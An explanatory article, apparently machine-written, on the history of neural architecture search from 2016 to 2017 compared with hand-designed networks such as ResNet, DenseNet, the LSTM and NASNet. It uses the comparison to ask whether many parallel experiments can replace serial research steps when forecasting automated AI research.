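# Neural architecture search on hundreds of processors compared with human design, 2016 to 2026

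## How networks were designed by hand, and the idea of searching for them (before 2016)

Neural architecture search (NAS) is the automatic design of neural networks. A program proposes many candidate networks, trains them, often hundreds at a time, and keeps the best. Before 2016, people did most of this work by hand. A researcher thought of a change to a network, trained the new version for days or weeks, studied what had gone wrong, and only then knew what to try next. Architecture search replaces that sequence with many experiments run in parallel. Its record is therefore evidence about whether research still needs to proceed step by step when thousands of experiments can run at once.

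People who forecast AI progress need an answer, because automating AI research would give a laboratory very many copies of a capable researcher. Those copies could work in parallel, but they wouldn't speed up a sequence of steps that each depend on the last. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains that in standard growth models, each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by a constant proportion, however many there already are. The speed of progress is therefore proportional to the number of researchers raised to a fixed power. The AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI might automate its own development, uses a power of about 0.5 for coding labor by default. At that power, having 100 times as many coders is equivalent to having the original coders work 10 times as fast, and having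 10,000 times as many is equivalent to having them work 100 times as fast.

Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, thinks even a discount of this kind is too generous, because it sets no ceiling. Engineers with today's tools could not double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many of them there were, because improvements take several rounds of finding, building and testing. AI experiments have the same "serial depth", in that parts of each one must wait for earlier parts, so extra chips allow more experiments but not shorter ones. He does not claim that the ceiling is low, and he considers its height an empirical question that hardly anyone has studied. Architecture search provides a partial measurement, because it shows what people got from running thousands of experiments. It increases the number of experiments, not researchers, so it reveals little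 about how a million AI researchers would coordinate.

### Architectures, weights and benchmarks

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "frog", by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer combines its inputs using adjustable numbers, called weights, and then applies a simple function to the result. The network's architecture specifies which layers it has, what operation each performs, and how they connect. In the convolutional networks common in image recognition, for instance, a layer slides small filters across the image, and the architecture sets the size of the filters and the stride, or how many pixels a filter moves at a time.

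Training sets the weights. An algorithm compares the network's outputs with the right answers, then works backward from the last layer to the first, computing whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the error. These directions make up the gradient. The algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly in these directions and repeats the process many thousands of times. Training doesn't change the architecture, which somebody has to choose beforehand. Somebody also has to choose the training recipe: how long to train, how to handle the images, and what measures, if any, to take against overfitting. A network overfits when it fits the peculiarities of its training examples and then does badly on new ones.

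To detect overfitting, researchers divide their data into three sets. They train networks on the training set, compare designs on the validation set, and report the final error on a test set that played no part in any choice. This division matters even more when a program chooses the design than when a person does. A program that picks the best of several thousand validation scores will tend to pick a network that was lucky as well as good, so the winning score overstates how well that network performs on new data.

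Most comparisons between human and automatic design use CIFAR-10, ImageNet or Penn Treebank. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in 10 classes. Its images are 32 by 32 pixels, and the dataset is small enough that a program can train thousands of networks on it. The standard version of ImageNet, which comes from an annual competition, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, with 50,000 more for validation and 100,000 for the test. Researchers report top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's first guess is wrong, and top-5 error, the share for which the right label is not among its five best guesses. Penn Treebank is a text of about a million words with a vocabulary of 10,000, and the task is to predict the next word. The usual score is perplexity, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 80 is on average as uncertain as if it were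 choosing among 80 equally likely words.

### From AlexNet to very deep networks

The modern line of hand-designed image networks begins with AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The standard artificial neurons of the time used functions that flatten out for large inputs, where the gradient is close to zero and learning is slow. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead used max(0, x), which never flattens for positive inputs, and found that networks trained several times faster. Their network had 60 million weights, enough to overfit the 1.2 million training images. To reduce overfitting, they trained it on randomly cropped, mirrored and recolored copies of the images and used dropout, which switches off each neuron in certain layers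 with probability one half at every training step. Both techniques are part of the training method, so the architecture alone does not explain AlexNet's margin. One training run took five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), or 10 to 12 GPU-days.

A year later nobody could explain very well why AlexNet worked. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, argued that without such an explanation the design of better models is "reduced to trial-and-error". They built a tool that projects the activity inside a trained network back into an image, and applied it to AlexNet. The first-layer filters mostly captured very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. The second layer showed aliasing, the spurious patterns that come from sampling too sparsely, which they traced to the first layer's stride of 4. They shrank the first-layer filters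 from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and cut the stride to 2, which removed the artifacts and improved classification.

Small filters then made deeper networks practical. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) pointed out that three stacked layers of 3-by-3 filters cover the same 7-by-7 patch of image as a single layer of 7-by-7 filters. With C channels going in and out, the stack needs 27C² weights and the single layer 49C². The stack also applies a nonlinear function three times instead of once. When they replaced each pair of 3-by-3 layers in one of their networks with one 5-by-5 layer, the top-1 error rose by 7 percentage points. They also increased the depth from 11 layers to 19 while holding the rest of the design fixed, and error fell until it leveled off at 19. Training one network took two to three weeks on four GPUs, or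 56 to 84 GPU-days, which left little room for trying designs at random.

### Why deeper networks trained worse, and what ResNet did about it

Adding depth had improved networks up to 19 layers, but going much deeper could make them worse. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained "plain" networks, which only stack layers, on CIFAR-10, and the one with 56 layers did worse than the one with 20.

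The training error ruled out overfitting, which was the obvious explanation. An overfitted network does well on its training images and badly on new ones, but the 56-layer network did worse on both.

That result is strange because the 56-layer network could have matched the 20-layer one. Adding 36 layers that pass their input on unchanged to the trained 20-layer network would give a 56-layer network that computes the same function and so has the same training error. Weights at least that good therefore exist for the deep network, but the training algorithm failed to find them. The problem was in the optimization, not in what the deep network could represent.

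He and colleagues then tested the obvious explanations. In a deep network, the gradient can shrink toward zero on its way back to the early layers. The team's networks used batch normalization, which rescales each layer's output to keep signals from becoming too large or too small, and the researchers found nothing wrong with the gradients when they measured them. Training for three times as many steps did not fix the problem either.

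The argument about inserted layers contains a hint at the remedy. What the deep network apparently could not learn was to leave its input alone. For a stack of nonlinear layers this is an awkward function to approximate, while producing zero is easy, since the training algorithm only has to push the weights toward zero. So they changed what the layers had to learn. If H(x) is the function a block of layers ought to compute, let the layers compute only the difference F(x) = H(x) − x, and add the input back at the end:

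y = F(x) + x

The added x travels along a skip connection, a path around the layers that contains no weights. If the best output is x itself, F only has to go to zero, and if it is close to x, the layers only have to learn a small correction rather than rebuild the whole signal. The skip connection also gives the gradient a direct path back through the block, because the derivative of y with respect to x is F′(x) + 1, and the 1 remains however small F′(x) is.

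Since this kind of skip connection adds no weights, He and colleagues could compare networks that were otherwise identical. On ImageNet, the plain network had a top-1 error of 27.94% with 18 layers and 28.54% with 34. With skip connections, the figures were 27.88% and 25.03%. The change made almost no difference to accuracy at 18 layers, as one would expect if it only fixed a problem specific to deep networks. They also found that the layers' outputs were generally smaller than in the plain networks, which is consistent with the layers learning corrections. An ensemble of these residual networks, or ResNets, the largest with 152 layers, won the 2015 ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 3.57%.

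"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" traced the failure of plain deep networks to the difficulty of training them, but left the cause of that difficulty for later work. Highway networks, published the same year, also had skip connections, with adjustable gates. A program that tried layouts at random might have found the same connection if its designers had allowed a layer's input to be added to its output. But it would not have provided the reason for using the connection, which was what other researchers could build on.

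### DenseNet, and how to read the scores

In the same experiments, a ResNet with 1,202 layers reached a training error below 0.1% on CIFAR-10, so optimization was no longer the problem, but its test error of 7.93% was worse than that of a 110-layer version. Other researchers responded by developing stochastic depth, which drops whole layers at random during training. This reduced the test error of a 1,202-layer ResNet to 4.91%. The results also showed that many layers were contributing very little.

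Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016) started from this redundancy in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*. They also suspected that adding a layer's input to its output might impede the flow of information. In their DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, concatenated rather than summed. A block of L layers therefore has L(L+1)/2 connections, compared with L in a plain block. Because every earlier output stays available, layers don't need weights to copy it forward, and they can be very narrow, some adding only 12 new channels each.

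Huang and colleagues collected these CIFAR-10 test errors for hand-designed networks, all trained with shifted or mirrored copies of the images:

| Network | Layers | Weights (millions) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 110 | 1.7 | 6.61 |
| ResNet with stochastic depth | 1,202 | 10.2 | 4.91 |
| ResNet, reordered layers | 1,001 | 10.2 | 4.62 |
| Wide ResNet | 28 | 36.5 | 4.17 |
| DenseNet | 100 | 27.2 | 3.74 |
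| DenseNet, compressed, small | 100 | 0.8 | 4.51 |
| DenseNet, compressed, large | 190 | 25.6 | 3.46 |

Some of this progress came just from making networks larger. The Wide ResNet reached 4.17% error mainly by using more filters in every layer, rather than through insight into a failure. But size can't explain why the compressed DenseNet, with 0.8 million weights, slightly beat a ResNet with more than ten times as many.

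Chance also affects the error, because each training run starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, and a different seed gives a somewhat different network. When He and colleagues trained their 110-layer ResNet five times, the errors averaged 6.61% with a standard deviation of 0.16, and the best run came in at 6.43%. On 10,000 test images, 0.16 percentage points is 16 images. The gap between the two best DenseNets in the table is 28 images. By 2016, hand design had brought the error so low that an automated search would be trying to improve on it by a few dozen images.

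### What a search consists of

Before a program can choose an architecture, people have to define a search space, the set of architectures it may propose. The size of this set grows quickly with the number of choices. Suppose a network has ten layers, each with one of four filter sizes. Because the designers already know about skip connections, they also let the program add or omit one between any two layers that are not neighbors. This search space contains 4¹⁰ × 2³⁶ architectures, about 7 × 10¹⁶.

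The search strategy is the rule that picks the next candidate. It may be a learning algorithm that is rewarded for good proposals, or an evolutionary algorithm that makes small changes to the best candidates so far. Evaluation is how the program scores a candidate, in the simplest case by training it and measuring its error on the validation set. This step takes nearly all the computing time, so researchers are strongly tempted to shorten it.

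The simplest strategy is random search, which draws candidates at random from the space, tests them all, and keeps the best. If a program draws n candidates, the chance that at least one belongs to the best 1% of the space is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For 300 candidates, that is about 95%, however large the space is. But the best 1% of a poor space is still poor, and the program must be able to identify a good candidate when it has drawn one. Random sampling, by contrast, draws a single candidate and keeps it untested. Its results, averaged over many draws, measure how good the space is before any searching.

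A round of a search is one batch of candidates trained at the same time. Dividing the number of candidates tested by the number trained at once gives a rough count of the rounds. The 800-GPU search of 2016, for example, tested 12,800 candidates, 800 at a time, in about 16 rounds. The count is rough because many programs start a new candidate whenever a processor becomes free, without waiting for the rest of the batch. Random search could test all 12,800 candidates in a single round, given enough processors, with equally good results. A program that learns from its results needs multiple rounds because candidates trained at the same time can't benefit from one another's scores, so in a search of this size it has only about 16 chances to build on what it has found.

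### Ten thousand recurrent networks

In 2015, three researchers working at Google carried out a large search over recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a state, or running memory, from each step to the next.

The standard recurrent network was the Long Short-Term Memory, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed by hand in 1997 to address a problem with simple recurrent networks. In those networks, the gradient passes through the same weights at every step, so it tends to shrink or grow exponentially over a long sequence. The LSTM computes a change to its state and adds it to the old state, much as a ResNet block would add its correction eighteen years later. It also has several gates, which multiply signals by adjustable factors. The forget gate, for example, controls how much of the old state is kept at each step. Critics found the design arbitrary,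 and in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015) investigated whether a much better one existed.

Their program kept a list of the 100 best architectures so far, which at first held only the LSTM and the Gated Recurrent Unit (GRU), a similar but simpler hand-designed architecture from 2014. At each step the program either tested a listed architecture with 20 more training settings or altered one to make a new candidate, for example by replacing, inserting or removing an operation. Each new candidate first had to memorize and repeat five symbols, and nine in ten failed. The rest moved on to three tasks: adding and subtracting numbers with distracting characters mixed in, predicting the next character of artificial XML code, and predicting words in Penn Treebank. A candidate had to reach 90% of the GRU's performance on one task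 to move on to the next. In all, the program tried 10,000 architectures and 230,000 combinations of architecture and training settings.

The three best finds, MUT1 to MUT3, all looked like the GRU. The first three columns below give the percentage of correct predictions, and the last gives test perplexity on Penn Treebank for larger networks trained with dropout:

| Design | Arithmetic | XML | Penn Treebank | Perplexity with dropout |
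|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 89.2 | 42.5 | 8.91 | 81.4 |
| LSTM, forget-gate bias of 1 | 90.2 | 44.4 | 8.95 | 79.8 |
| GRU | 89.6 | 46.0 | 9.07 | 91.7 |
| MUT1 | 92.1 | 47.5 | 8.97 | 94.6 |
| MUT2 | 89.7 | 47.3 | 9.04 | 90.2 |
| MUT3 | 90.7 | 46.5 | 9.16 | 89.5 |

MUT1 beat the LSTM on all three tasks used in the search, by 5 points on XML but only barely on Penn Treebank. When the language models were trained with dropout, as any good one would have been, the LSTM beat every design the program had found. The search had run without dropout because the networks that used it were too large and took too much computation to test by the thousand.

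Practitioners usually started an LSTM with small random weights, which leaves the forget gate at about 0.5. The old state then loses half its strength at every step, and after 20 steps about a millionth remains. Adding 1 to the gate's bias, a constant inside it, keeps the gate more nearly open when training begins. As the second row of the table shows, this change to a single starting value improved the LSTM in every column. Jozefowicz and colleagues judged that it closed the gap to the GRU, although a small gap remained on XML. They recommended it for every LSTM, as Gers and colleagues had in 2000 in the paper that introduced the forget gate, but many practitioners had never heard of it.

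The result may reflect the strength of the LSTM or the weakness of the search. Jozefowicz and colleagues criticized the search themselves, noting that their program had found nothing that differed much from its parents and that testing candidates took too much computation to allow a much longer run. The search rules also kept candidates similar to existing designs, since each one descended from the LSTM or the GRU by small changes and was discarded if it performed much worse than the GRU. If much better architectures existed, they wrote, these were "not trivial to find". In 2017, people designed a much better architecture for language, the Transformer, by hand. It has no recurrent state, so no number of mutations in this search space would have produced it.

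## Reinforcement-learning search on 800 and then 500 GPUs (2016 to 2017)

The 2015 search altered designs that people had already made. Zoph and Le (2016), at Google Brain, instead had a program design whole image networks from scratch. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a small network, the controller, to propose larger ones, and rewarded it when its proposals did well. Programs had searched for architectures since at least the late 1980s, as White, Safari and colleagues (2022) point out in their survey, *Neural Architecture Search*, but few people paid attention before Zoph and Le's paper.

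### How the controller writes a network

The controller is an LSTM with two layers of 35 units, and it represents an architecture as a string of tokens. For each convolutional layer, it chooses a filter height, then a filter width, then a number of filters, each from a short menu. For each choice, it computes one score per option, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The program samples an option according to those probabilities and feeds it back into the controller, so that later choices can depend on earlier ones.

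Skip connections let a layer take input from any number of earlier layers, so when the controller reaches layer N, it computes a separate probability of connecting each of the N − 1 layers before it. Connections sampled this way often don't form a working network, so Zoph and Le added repair rules. A layer with no input receives the image. If a layer's inputs differ in size, the program pads the smaller ones with zeros and concatenates them all. Any output that no later layer uses goes to the final classifier.

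For CIFAR-10, the search chose each layer's filter height and width from 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels and its number of filters from 24, 36, 48 or 64. With an optional connection between each of the 105 pairs of layers, a 15-layer network has 64¹⁵ × 2¹⁰⁵ possible layouts, about 5 × 10⁵⁸. The search tested 12,800 candidates.

The program trained each candidate for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, on 45,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images and kept the other 5,000 for validation. The reward was the best validation accuracy of the last five epochs, cubed. Cubing widens the gap between good candidates, so accuracies of 90% and 95% become rewards of 0.73 and 0.86.

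### Turning a score into a better proposal

Ordinary training can't improve the controller, because there is no derivative of a network's final accuracy with respect to the choice between a filter height of 3 and one of 5. Zoph and Le used REINFORCE, a rule that Williams published in 1992, which makes choices more likely when a high reward follows them. The controller's weights move in the direction

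∇J ≈ (1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | aₜ₋₁, …, a₁) · (Rₖ − b)

Here J is the expected reward, m is the number of candidates in the batch, aₜ is the t-th choice in candidate k, and Rₖ is that candidate's reward. The baseline b is a moving average of earlier results.

Suppose the controller gives each of the four filter heights a probability of 25% and draws 3. The candidate reaches 90% accuracy, for a reward of 0.729, and the baseline is 0.679, so Rₖ − b is 0.05. For a softmax, the gradient of log P is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for the score of the chosen option and −0.25 for each of the others. If the update acts directly on the scores with a step size of 1 (the real steps were much smaller), the score for 3 rises by 0.0375 and the others fall by 0.0125. The probability of drawing 3 then rises from 25% to 25.9%. If the candidate had reached only 85%, for a reward of 0.614, the probability would have dropped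 to 23.8%.

Without the baseline b, every reward would be positive, so each choice would become more likely whenever the controller made it. Subtracting b removes much of this noise. It introduces no bias because the average of ∇ log P over all options, weighted by their probabilities, is the gradient of their total probability. That total is always 1, so its gradient is zero.

Even so, the reward is a crude signal. For a 15-layer candidate, the controller receives a single number covering 45 choices of size and 105 choices of connection, so a good filter in a poor network gets the same low reward as the bad choices around it. These errors average out only over many candidates. The reward also doesn't show why a network failed. When He and colleagues found that deep networks did badly, they compared training error with test error and measured the gradients, which pointed them to the remedy.

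### Eight hundred networks at a time

Zoph and Le ran 100 copies of the controller, and each copy proposed eight candidates, so 800 networks were training at once on 800 GPUs. When a copy's eight candidates had finished training, the copy computed its gradient and sent it to 20 servers that held the controller's weights. It then took the updated weights and proposed eight more candidates. The copies ran asynchronously, so none waited for the others.

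This keeps the processors busy but makes the updates stale. While one copy's candidates are training, the other 99 copies send in roughly 99 updates, so the controller has already changed by the time that copy's gradient is applied. The search made about 1,600 updates in only about 16 rounds. In the same time, one person with one GPU could have trained about 16 such networks, learning from each before starting the next. The other 799 GPUs increased the number of networks trained in each round.

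Few other methods could have used so many processors on one problem. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reports that large-scale results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100 GPUs, because splitting the data for a single network among more GPUs brought diminishing returns. It lists architecture search among the approaches that allowed more parallelism in 2016 and 2017.

### The result on CIFAR-10, and the help it had

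Zoph and Le compared the networks from their search with hand-designed ones, including these DenseNets:

| Network | Layers | Weights (millions) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched, strides fixed | 15 | 4.2 | 5.50 |
| Searched, strides chosen by controller | 20 | 2.5 | 6.01 |
| Searched, pooling placed by hand | 39 | 7.1 | 4.47 |
| The same, with 40 more filters per layer | 39 | 37.4 | 3.65 |
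| DenseNet | 40 | 1.0 | 5.24 |
| DenseNet | 100 | 7.0 | 4.10 |
| DenseNet | 100 | 27.2 | 3.74 |
| DenseNet, compressed | 190 | 25.6 | 3.46 |

The best searched network misclassified nine fewer test images than the DenseNet with 3.74% error and ran 1.05 times as fast. It misclassified 19 more than the compressed DenseNet, but Zoph and Le considered that comparison inexact because the compressed DenseNet saves weights with 1-by-1 filters in a way their network did not. Changing the random seed had typically changed the error of a 110-layer ResNet by 16 images, so neither gap is strong evidence that one network is better. When both networks had about 7 million weights, the hand-designed one misclassified 37 fewer images than the searched one.

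People also did much of the work on the searched networks. Results got worse when the controller could choose strides, which determine where the image shrinks, and Zoph and Le attributed this to the larger search space. For the 39-layer network, they placed pooling layers, which merge neighboring pixels, at layers 13 and 24 themselves. They also had the controller design only 13 layers, each standing for a block of three, and choose from smaller filter counts. That brought the error to 4.47%. They then added 40 filters to every layer, which removed another 82 errors, about nine times the margin by which the final network beat the DenseNet.

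Zoph and Le made other decisions that applied throughout. They started candidates at 6 layers and added 2 more after every 1,600 candidates. They took the training settings from the DenseNet paper. After the search, they ran a small grid search, trying every combination of a few values for the learning rate, the time at which it drops and two other settings. The first three rows of the table look like ordinary research, in which people try one version and then change the setup for the next, except that each step contains a large automated experiment.

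The pattern of skip connections that the controller chose for the 15-layer network contributed surprisingly little to its accuracy. When Zoph and Le removed all the skip connections, the error rose from 5.50% to 7.97%. When they instead connected every layer to every later one, which takes no search, the error rose only to 5.56%, or six more misclassified images. Having skip connections, an option that people had given the controller, therefore mattered far more than which ones it chose.

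### A recurrent cell for Penn Treebank

The language result looked stronger. For language, the controller designed a recurrent cell, the set of operations that a network repeats for each word. Each candidate cell was a tree whose eight leaves took in the current word and the cell's previous output. At each node, the controller chose whether to add or multiply the inputs and which of four simple functions to apply. Zoph and Le also gave the cell a memory state, copied from the LSTM, and the controller chose where it entered and left the tree. The search space contained about 6 × 10¹⁶ cells.

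The program tested 15,000 candidate cells, 400 at a time. Zoph and Le specify that this search ran on 400 CPUs, the general-purpose processors of ordinary computers, not GPUs. Each candidate trained for 35 epochs, and the reward was a constant, usually 80, divided by the square of the validation perplexity. A grid search then tuned the learning rate, initial weights, dropout rates and learning-rate schedule for the winning cell.

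The largest version of the searched model reached a test perplexity of 62.4. The previous best was 66.0, from the recurrent highway network, a hand-designed model that updates its state ten times per word. Some of the gain came from size, since the searched model had 54 million weights and the highway network had 24 million. With 25 million weights, the searched model scored 64.0 and ran more than twice as fast as the highway network. The gain also depended on using the same word vectors for input and output, a technique that other researchers had just introduced, and without it the searched model's perplexity was 67.9.

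Still, the cell seemed to be a real improvement on the LSTM. When Zoph and Le used it to predict single characters, it needed 1.228 bits per character, against 1.243 for their own LSTM of the same size. They also put it in place of the LSTM in Google's translation system, without retuning, and gained 0.5 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. The best cell from their random search over the same space was worse than the controller's. The 2015 search had not beaten a well-initialized LSTM on this text, but a better search now appeared to have done so.

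### How the LSTM overtook the searched cell

In *Revisiting Activation Regularization for Language RNNs*, Merity, McCann and Socher (2017) pointed out that Zoph and Le had tuned their own cell extensively but had never done the same for a standard LSTM. The tuning might therefore explain much of the gain. Merity and his colleagues trained a standard LSTM with 51 million weights, adding two simple penalties, one on large outputs and one on sudden changes in output. Without extensive tuning, it reached a perplexity of 65.4, which was 3 points worse than the searched cell.

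In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) compared the LSTM, the highway network and the searched cell with the same number of weights, using an automatic tuner to choose the learning rate, dropout rates and a few other settings for each. They retrained models with different seeds and estimated that a perplexity gap of 1.0 was reliable. With 24 million weights, a four-layer LSTM reached a perplexity of 58.3 on Penn Treebank, and the searched cell reached 59.7. With one layer each, the two were practically level, at 59.5 and 59.7. The highway network came last at 62.2.

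So the searched cell had no advantage even on the text used to select it, and it did worse elsewhere. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles about twice as large, it scored 69.8 against 65.9 for the LSTM. On a large character-level dataset it needed 1.33 bits per character against 1.30, and the gap was wider for smaller models. Melis and colleagues suspected that the cell had overfitted to Penn Treebank, but they had tested it with only one layer on the word-level texts and did not consider the point settled. Better tuning had also improved the searched cell's score from 64.0 to 59.7, a gain twice as large as its original lead over a highway network of similar size.

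Melis and colleagues also used a large automated search rather than tuning by hand. Their tuner needed about 1,500 trials to find the best settings for the four-layer LSTM. They searched over the training recipe and left the 1997 architecture nearly unchanged.

In parallel work, however, Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017) did slightly better by trial and error, reaching 57.3 with an unmodified LSTM of 24 million weights in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*. Ordinary dropout was known to work poorly in recurrent networks because it switches off different neurons at every word, which keeps erasing what the state should preserve. Their version, the AWD-LSTM, instead drops half of the weights that carry the state forward and keeps the same ones switched off through the whole stretch of text. They also averaged the network's weights over the last part of training, starting once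 the validation score had stopped improving.

They then removed one technique at a time. Without weight dropping, perplexity rose from 57.3 to 68.9, well above that of the searched cell. Using larger word vectors raised it to 65.6, training without averaging to 63.7, and removing dropout on whole words to 62.7. All four increases exceed the 3.6 points by which the searched cell had beaten the previous record.

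Three months later, Yang, Dai and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found an obstacle in a different part of the model. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) examined the final step, where a language model turns its summary of the context into a prediction. The model represents the context as a vector h of d numbers and each word as a vector w of the same length, and the word's score is the dot product h · w. A table of these scores, with a row for each context and a column for each word, is the product of a matrix with d columns and a matrix with d rows. Its rank is therefore at most d, so every row is a weighted sum of the same d rows.

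The logarithms of the true probabilities also form a table, A. Adding a constant to a whole row doesn't change the softmax's output, and doing this to any number of rows changes the rank by at most 1. If d is smaller than the rank of A minus 1, the model must get the probabilities wrong in some contexts, however good the rest of it is. In the AWD-LSTM, d was 400, while the rank of A could be as high as 10,000, the number of words in the vocabulary. Nobody can measure the true rank, but Yang and colleagues argued that it must be high because the likely next word depends on context in so many ways.

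Simply raising d adds many weights and leads to overfitting. They instead computed several softmaxes from different context vectors and averaged the resulting probabilities:

P(x | c) = Σₖ πₖ · softmax(hₖ · w)ₓ

The weights πₖ add up to 1 and depend on the context. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is not linear, so the table of log-probabilities can have a rank far above d. Averaging the context vectors before a single softmax would not help, because the average is another vector of length d. With this change and slightly fewer parameters, the AWD-LSTM's perplexity fell from 57.3 to 54.4.

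| Model on Penn Treebank | Weights (millions) | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent highway network | 24 | 66.0 |
| Searched cell | 25 | 64.0 |
| Searched cell, larger | 54 | 62.4 |
| Searched cell, tuned by Melis and colleagues | 24 | 59.7 |
| LSTM, tuned by Melis and colleagues | 24 | 58.3 |
| AWD-LSTM | 24 | 57.3 |
| AWD-LSTM with several softmaxes | 22 | 54.4 |

The limit that Yang and colleagues derived holds for any recurrent cell, including all 6 × 10¹⁶ in Zoph and Le's search space. Searching among cells could not have removed it, because Zoph and Le had fixed the output layer in advance. The improvement also depended on the AWD-LSTM, which came just before it. Yang and colleagues used the AWD-LSTM's training methods and added one diagnosis of their own.

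### NASNet: searching for a cell and stacking it

Zoph and Le meanwhile returned to images, working with two Google colleagues on a network for ImageNet, where training thousands of candidates would have taken too much computation. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) searched on CIFAR-10 for a small block, or cell, and built the ImageNet network by stacking copies of it. They had noticed that the best hand-designed networks, such as ResNet, repeat one pattern many times.

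The controller designed two cells. The normal cell leaves the height and width of the image unchanged, and the reduction cell halves them. Each cell consists of five blocks, and each block requires five choices: two inputs, an operation to apply to each, and whether to add or concatenate the results. The inputs may come from the two preceding cells or from earlier blocks in the same cell. The two cells together require 50 choices, which allow about 10³⁵ architectures by White and colleagues' count. The number of architectures doesn't grow with the depth of the final network, because people decide how many copies of the cells to stack.

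The search chose from 13 operations, which Zoph and colleagues had picked "based on their prevalence in the CNN literature" (CNNs are convolutional networks). They included pooling, ordinary filters of several sizes, the skip connection, and separable convolution, which takes little computation and filters each channel separately before mixing the channels. The search could arrange these operations in new ways but couldn't add new ones. The researchers also decided where the reduction cells went, doubled the number of filters whenever the image shrank, and applied every separable convolution twice because they had found that this helped.

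The search tested 20,000 candidates in about 44 rounds of 450. Each candidate was a small network trained for only 20 epochs. The team replaced REINFORCE with Proximal Policy Optimization, a newer reinforcement-learning method, because it was faster and more stable. They then fully trained the 250 best candidates and picked the best, which they named NASNet-A.

On CIFAR-10, NASNet-A set a record of 2.40% error, averaged over five runs. The previous record was 2.56%, set by Shake-Shake, a hand-designed ResNet variant that randomly mixes its branches during training. Both results used cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image. Without cutout, NASNet-A had 2.97% error and Shake-Shake 2.86%, with similar numbers of weights. Cutout therefore reduced NASNet-A's errors by 57 on the 10,000 test images. The choice of architecture made a smaller difference, with NASNet-A making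 16 fewer errors than Shake-Shake with cutout and 11 more without it.

The ImageNet results were much better evidence for the search. Zoph and colleagues kept the cells and trained new weights from scratch. In the table, multiply-adds measure the computation needed to classify one image, and top-1 accuracy is 100% minus the top-1 error:

| Network | Designed by | Multiply-adds (billions) | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
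|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | hand | 0.57 | 70.6 |
| ShuffleNet | hand | 0.52 | 70.9 |
| NASNet-A, small | search | 0.56 | 74.0 |
| Inception-v3 | hand | 5.7 | 78.8 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | hand | 13.2 | 80.1 |
| NASNet-A, medium | search | 4.9 | 80.8 |
| DPN-131 | hand | 32.0 | 81.5 |
| SENet | hand | 42.3 | 82.7 |
| NASNet-A, large | search | 23.8 | 82.7 |

The largest NASNet-A beat the best published network, DPN-131, by 1.2 percentage points. SENet, which was still unpublished, matched NASNet-A's accuracy but needed nearly 80% more computation. The fairest comparison is probably with Inception-v3, because Zoph and colleagues followed its training recipe closely. The medium NASNet-A was 2 points more accurate than Inception-v3 and used somewhat less computation. The recipes weren't identical, however, because the team had developed a new form of regularization for NASNet that drops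 paths inside the cells more often as training goes on. They reported that it improved the results significantly. The cells also raised the best score on a standard benchmark for finding objects in photographs from 39.1 to 43.1.

It is harder to say how much of this came from the controller. Zoph and colleagues also tested an equal number of cells drawn at random from the same space. In one passage they call random search "slightly worse" than reinforcement learning, with a smaller gap than in the 2016 paper, and conclude that the space was well constructed. In another they report that the controller's best candidate was more than 1 percentage point better, and that its top 5 and top 25 were also ahead on average. Both statements can be true because the 1-point lead is in validation accuracy after 20 epochs, probably on the usual 5,000 images, and they did not report whether it lasted through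 full training. By their own account, the main advance was the search space, which people designed.

### What the searches cost

Zoph and Le reported how many GPUs their CIFAR-10 search used but not how long it ran. The NASNet paper, which they co-wrote, gives the duration as 28 days on 800 GPUs, which is 22,400 GPU-days, or about 61 years on one GPU. A footnote in the same paper gives the total as 22,400 "GPU-hours", which is a misprint, since 800 GPUs would reach that total in 28 hours. White and colleagues write that the search took two weeks, which would halve the GPU time, but they cite only the 2016 paper, which gives no duration. They also attribute the Penn Treebank result to the 800 GPUs, although it came from CPUs. The 28-day figure is the better one, though it is unclear whether it covers one search or all the versions in the CIFAR-10 table.

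If the total GPU time covers a single search of 12,800 candidates, each candidate took an average of about 42 hours on one GPU. The search used as much GPU time as training 270 to 400 of Simonyan and Zisserman's deep ImageNet networks from 2014, though on different hardware.

The NASNet search used 500 GPUs for 4 days, or 2,000 GPU-days, which the footnote again mislabels as GPU-hours. The 2016 search used 11 times as much GPU time, but on slower GPUs, and Zoph and colleagues put the gain in efficiency at about 7 times. Most of the saving must have come from using less compute to test each candidate, because the second search trained more candidates than the first. Each one took 2.4 GPU-hours on average.

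*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) lists about 10,000 CPU-days of computation for the Penn Treebank search. None of these figures includes the researchers' time or the preliminary experiments that shaped the search spaces, and there are no comparable totals for the failed attempts behind ResNet, DenseNet or the AWD-LSTM. Google eventually released the winning architectures but, as Li and Talwalkar note, not the search code, so other laboratories couldn't have repeated the searches exactly even with enough processors.

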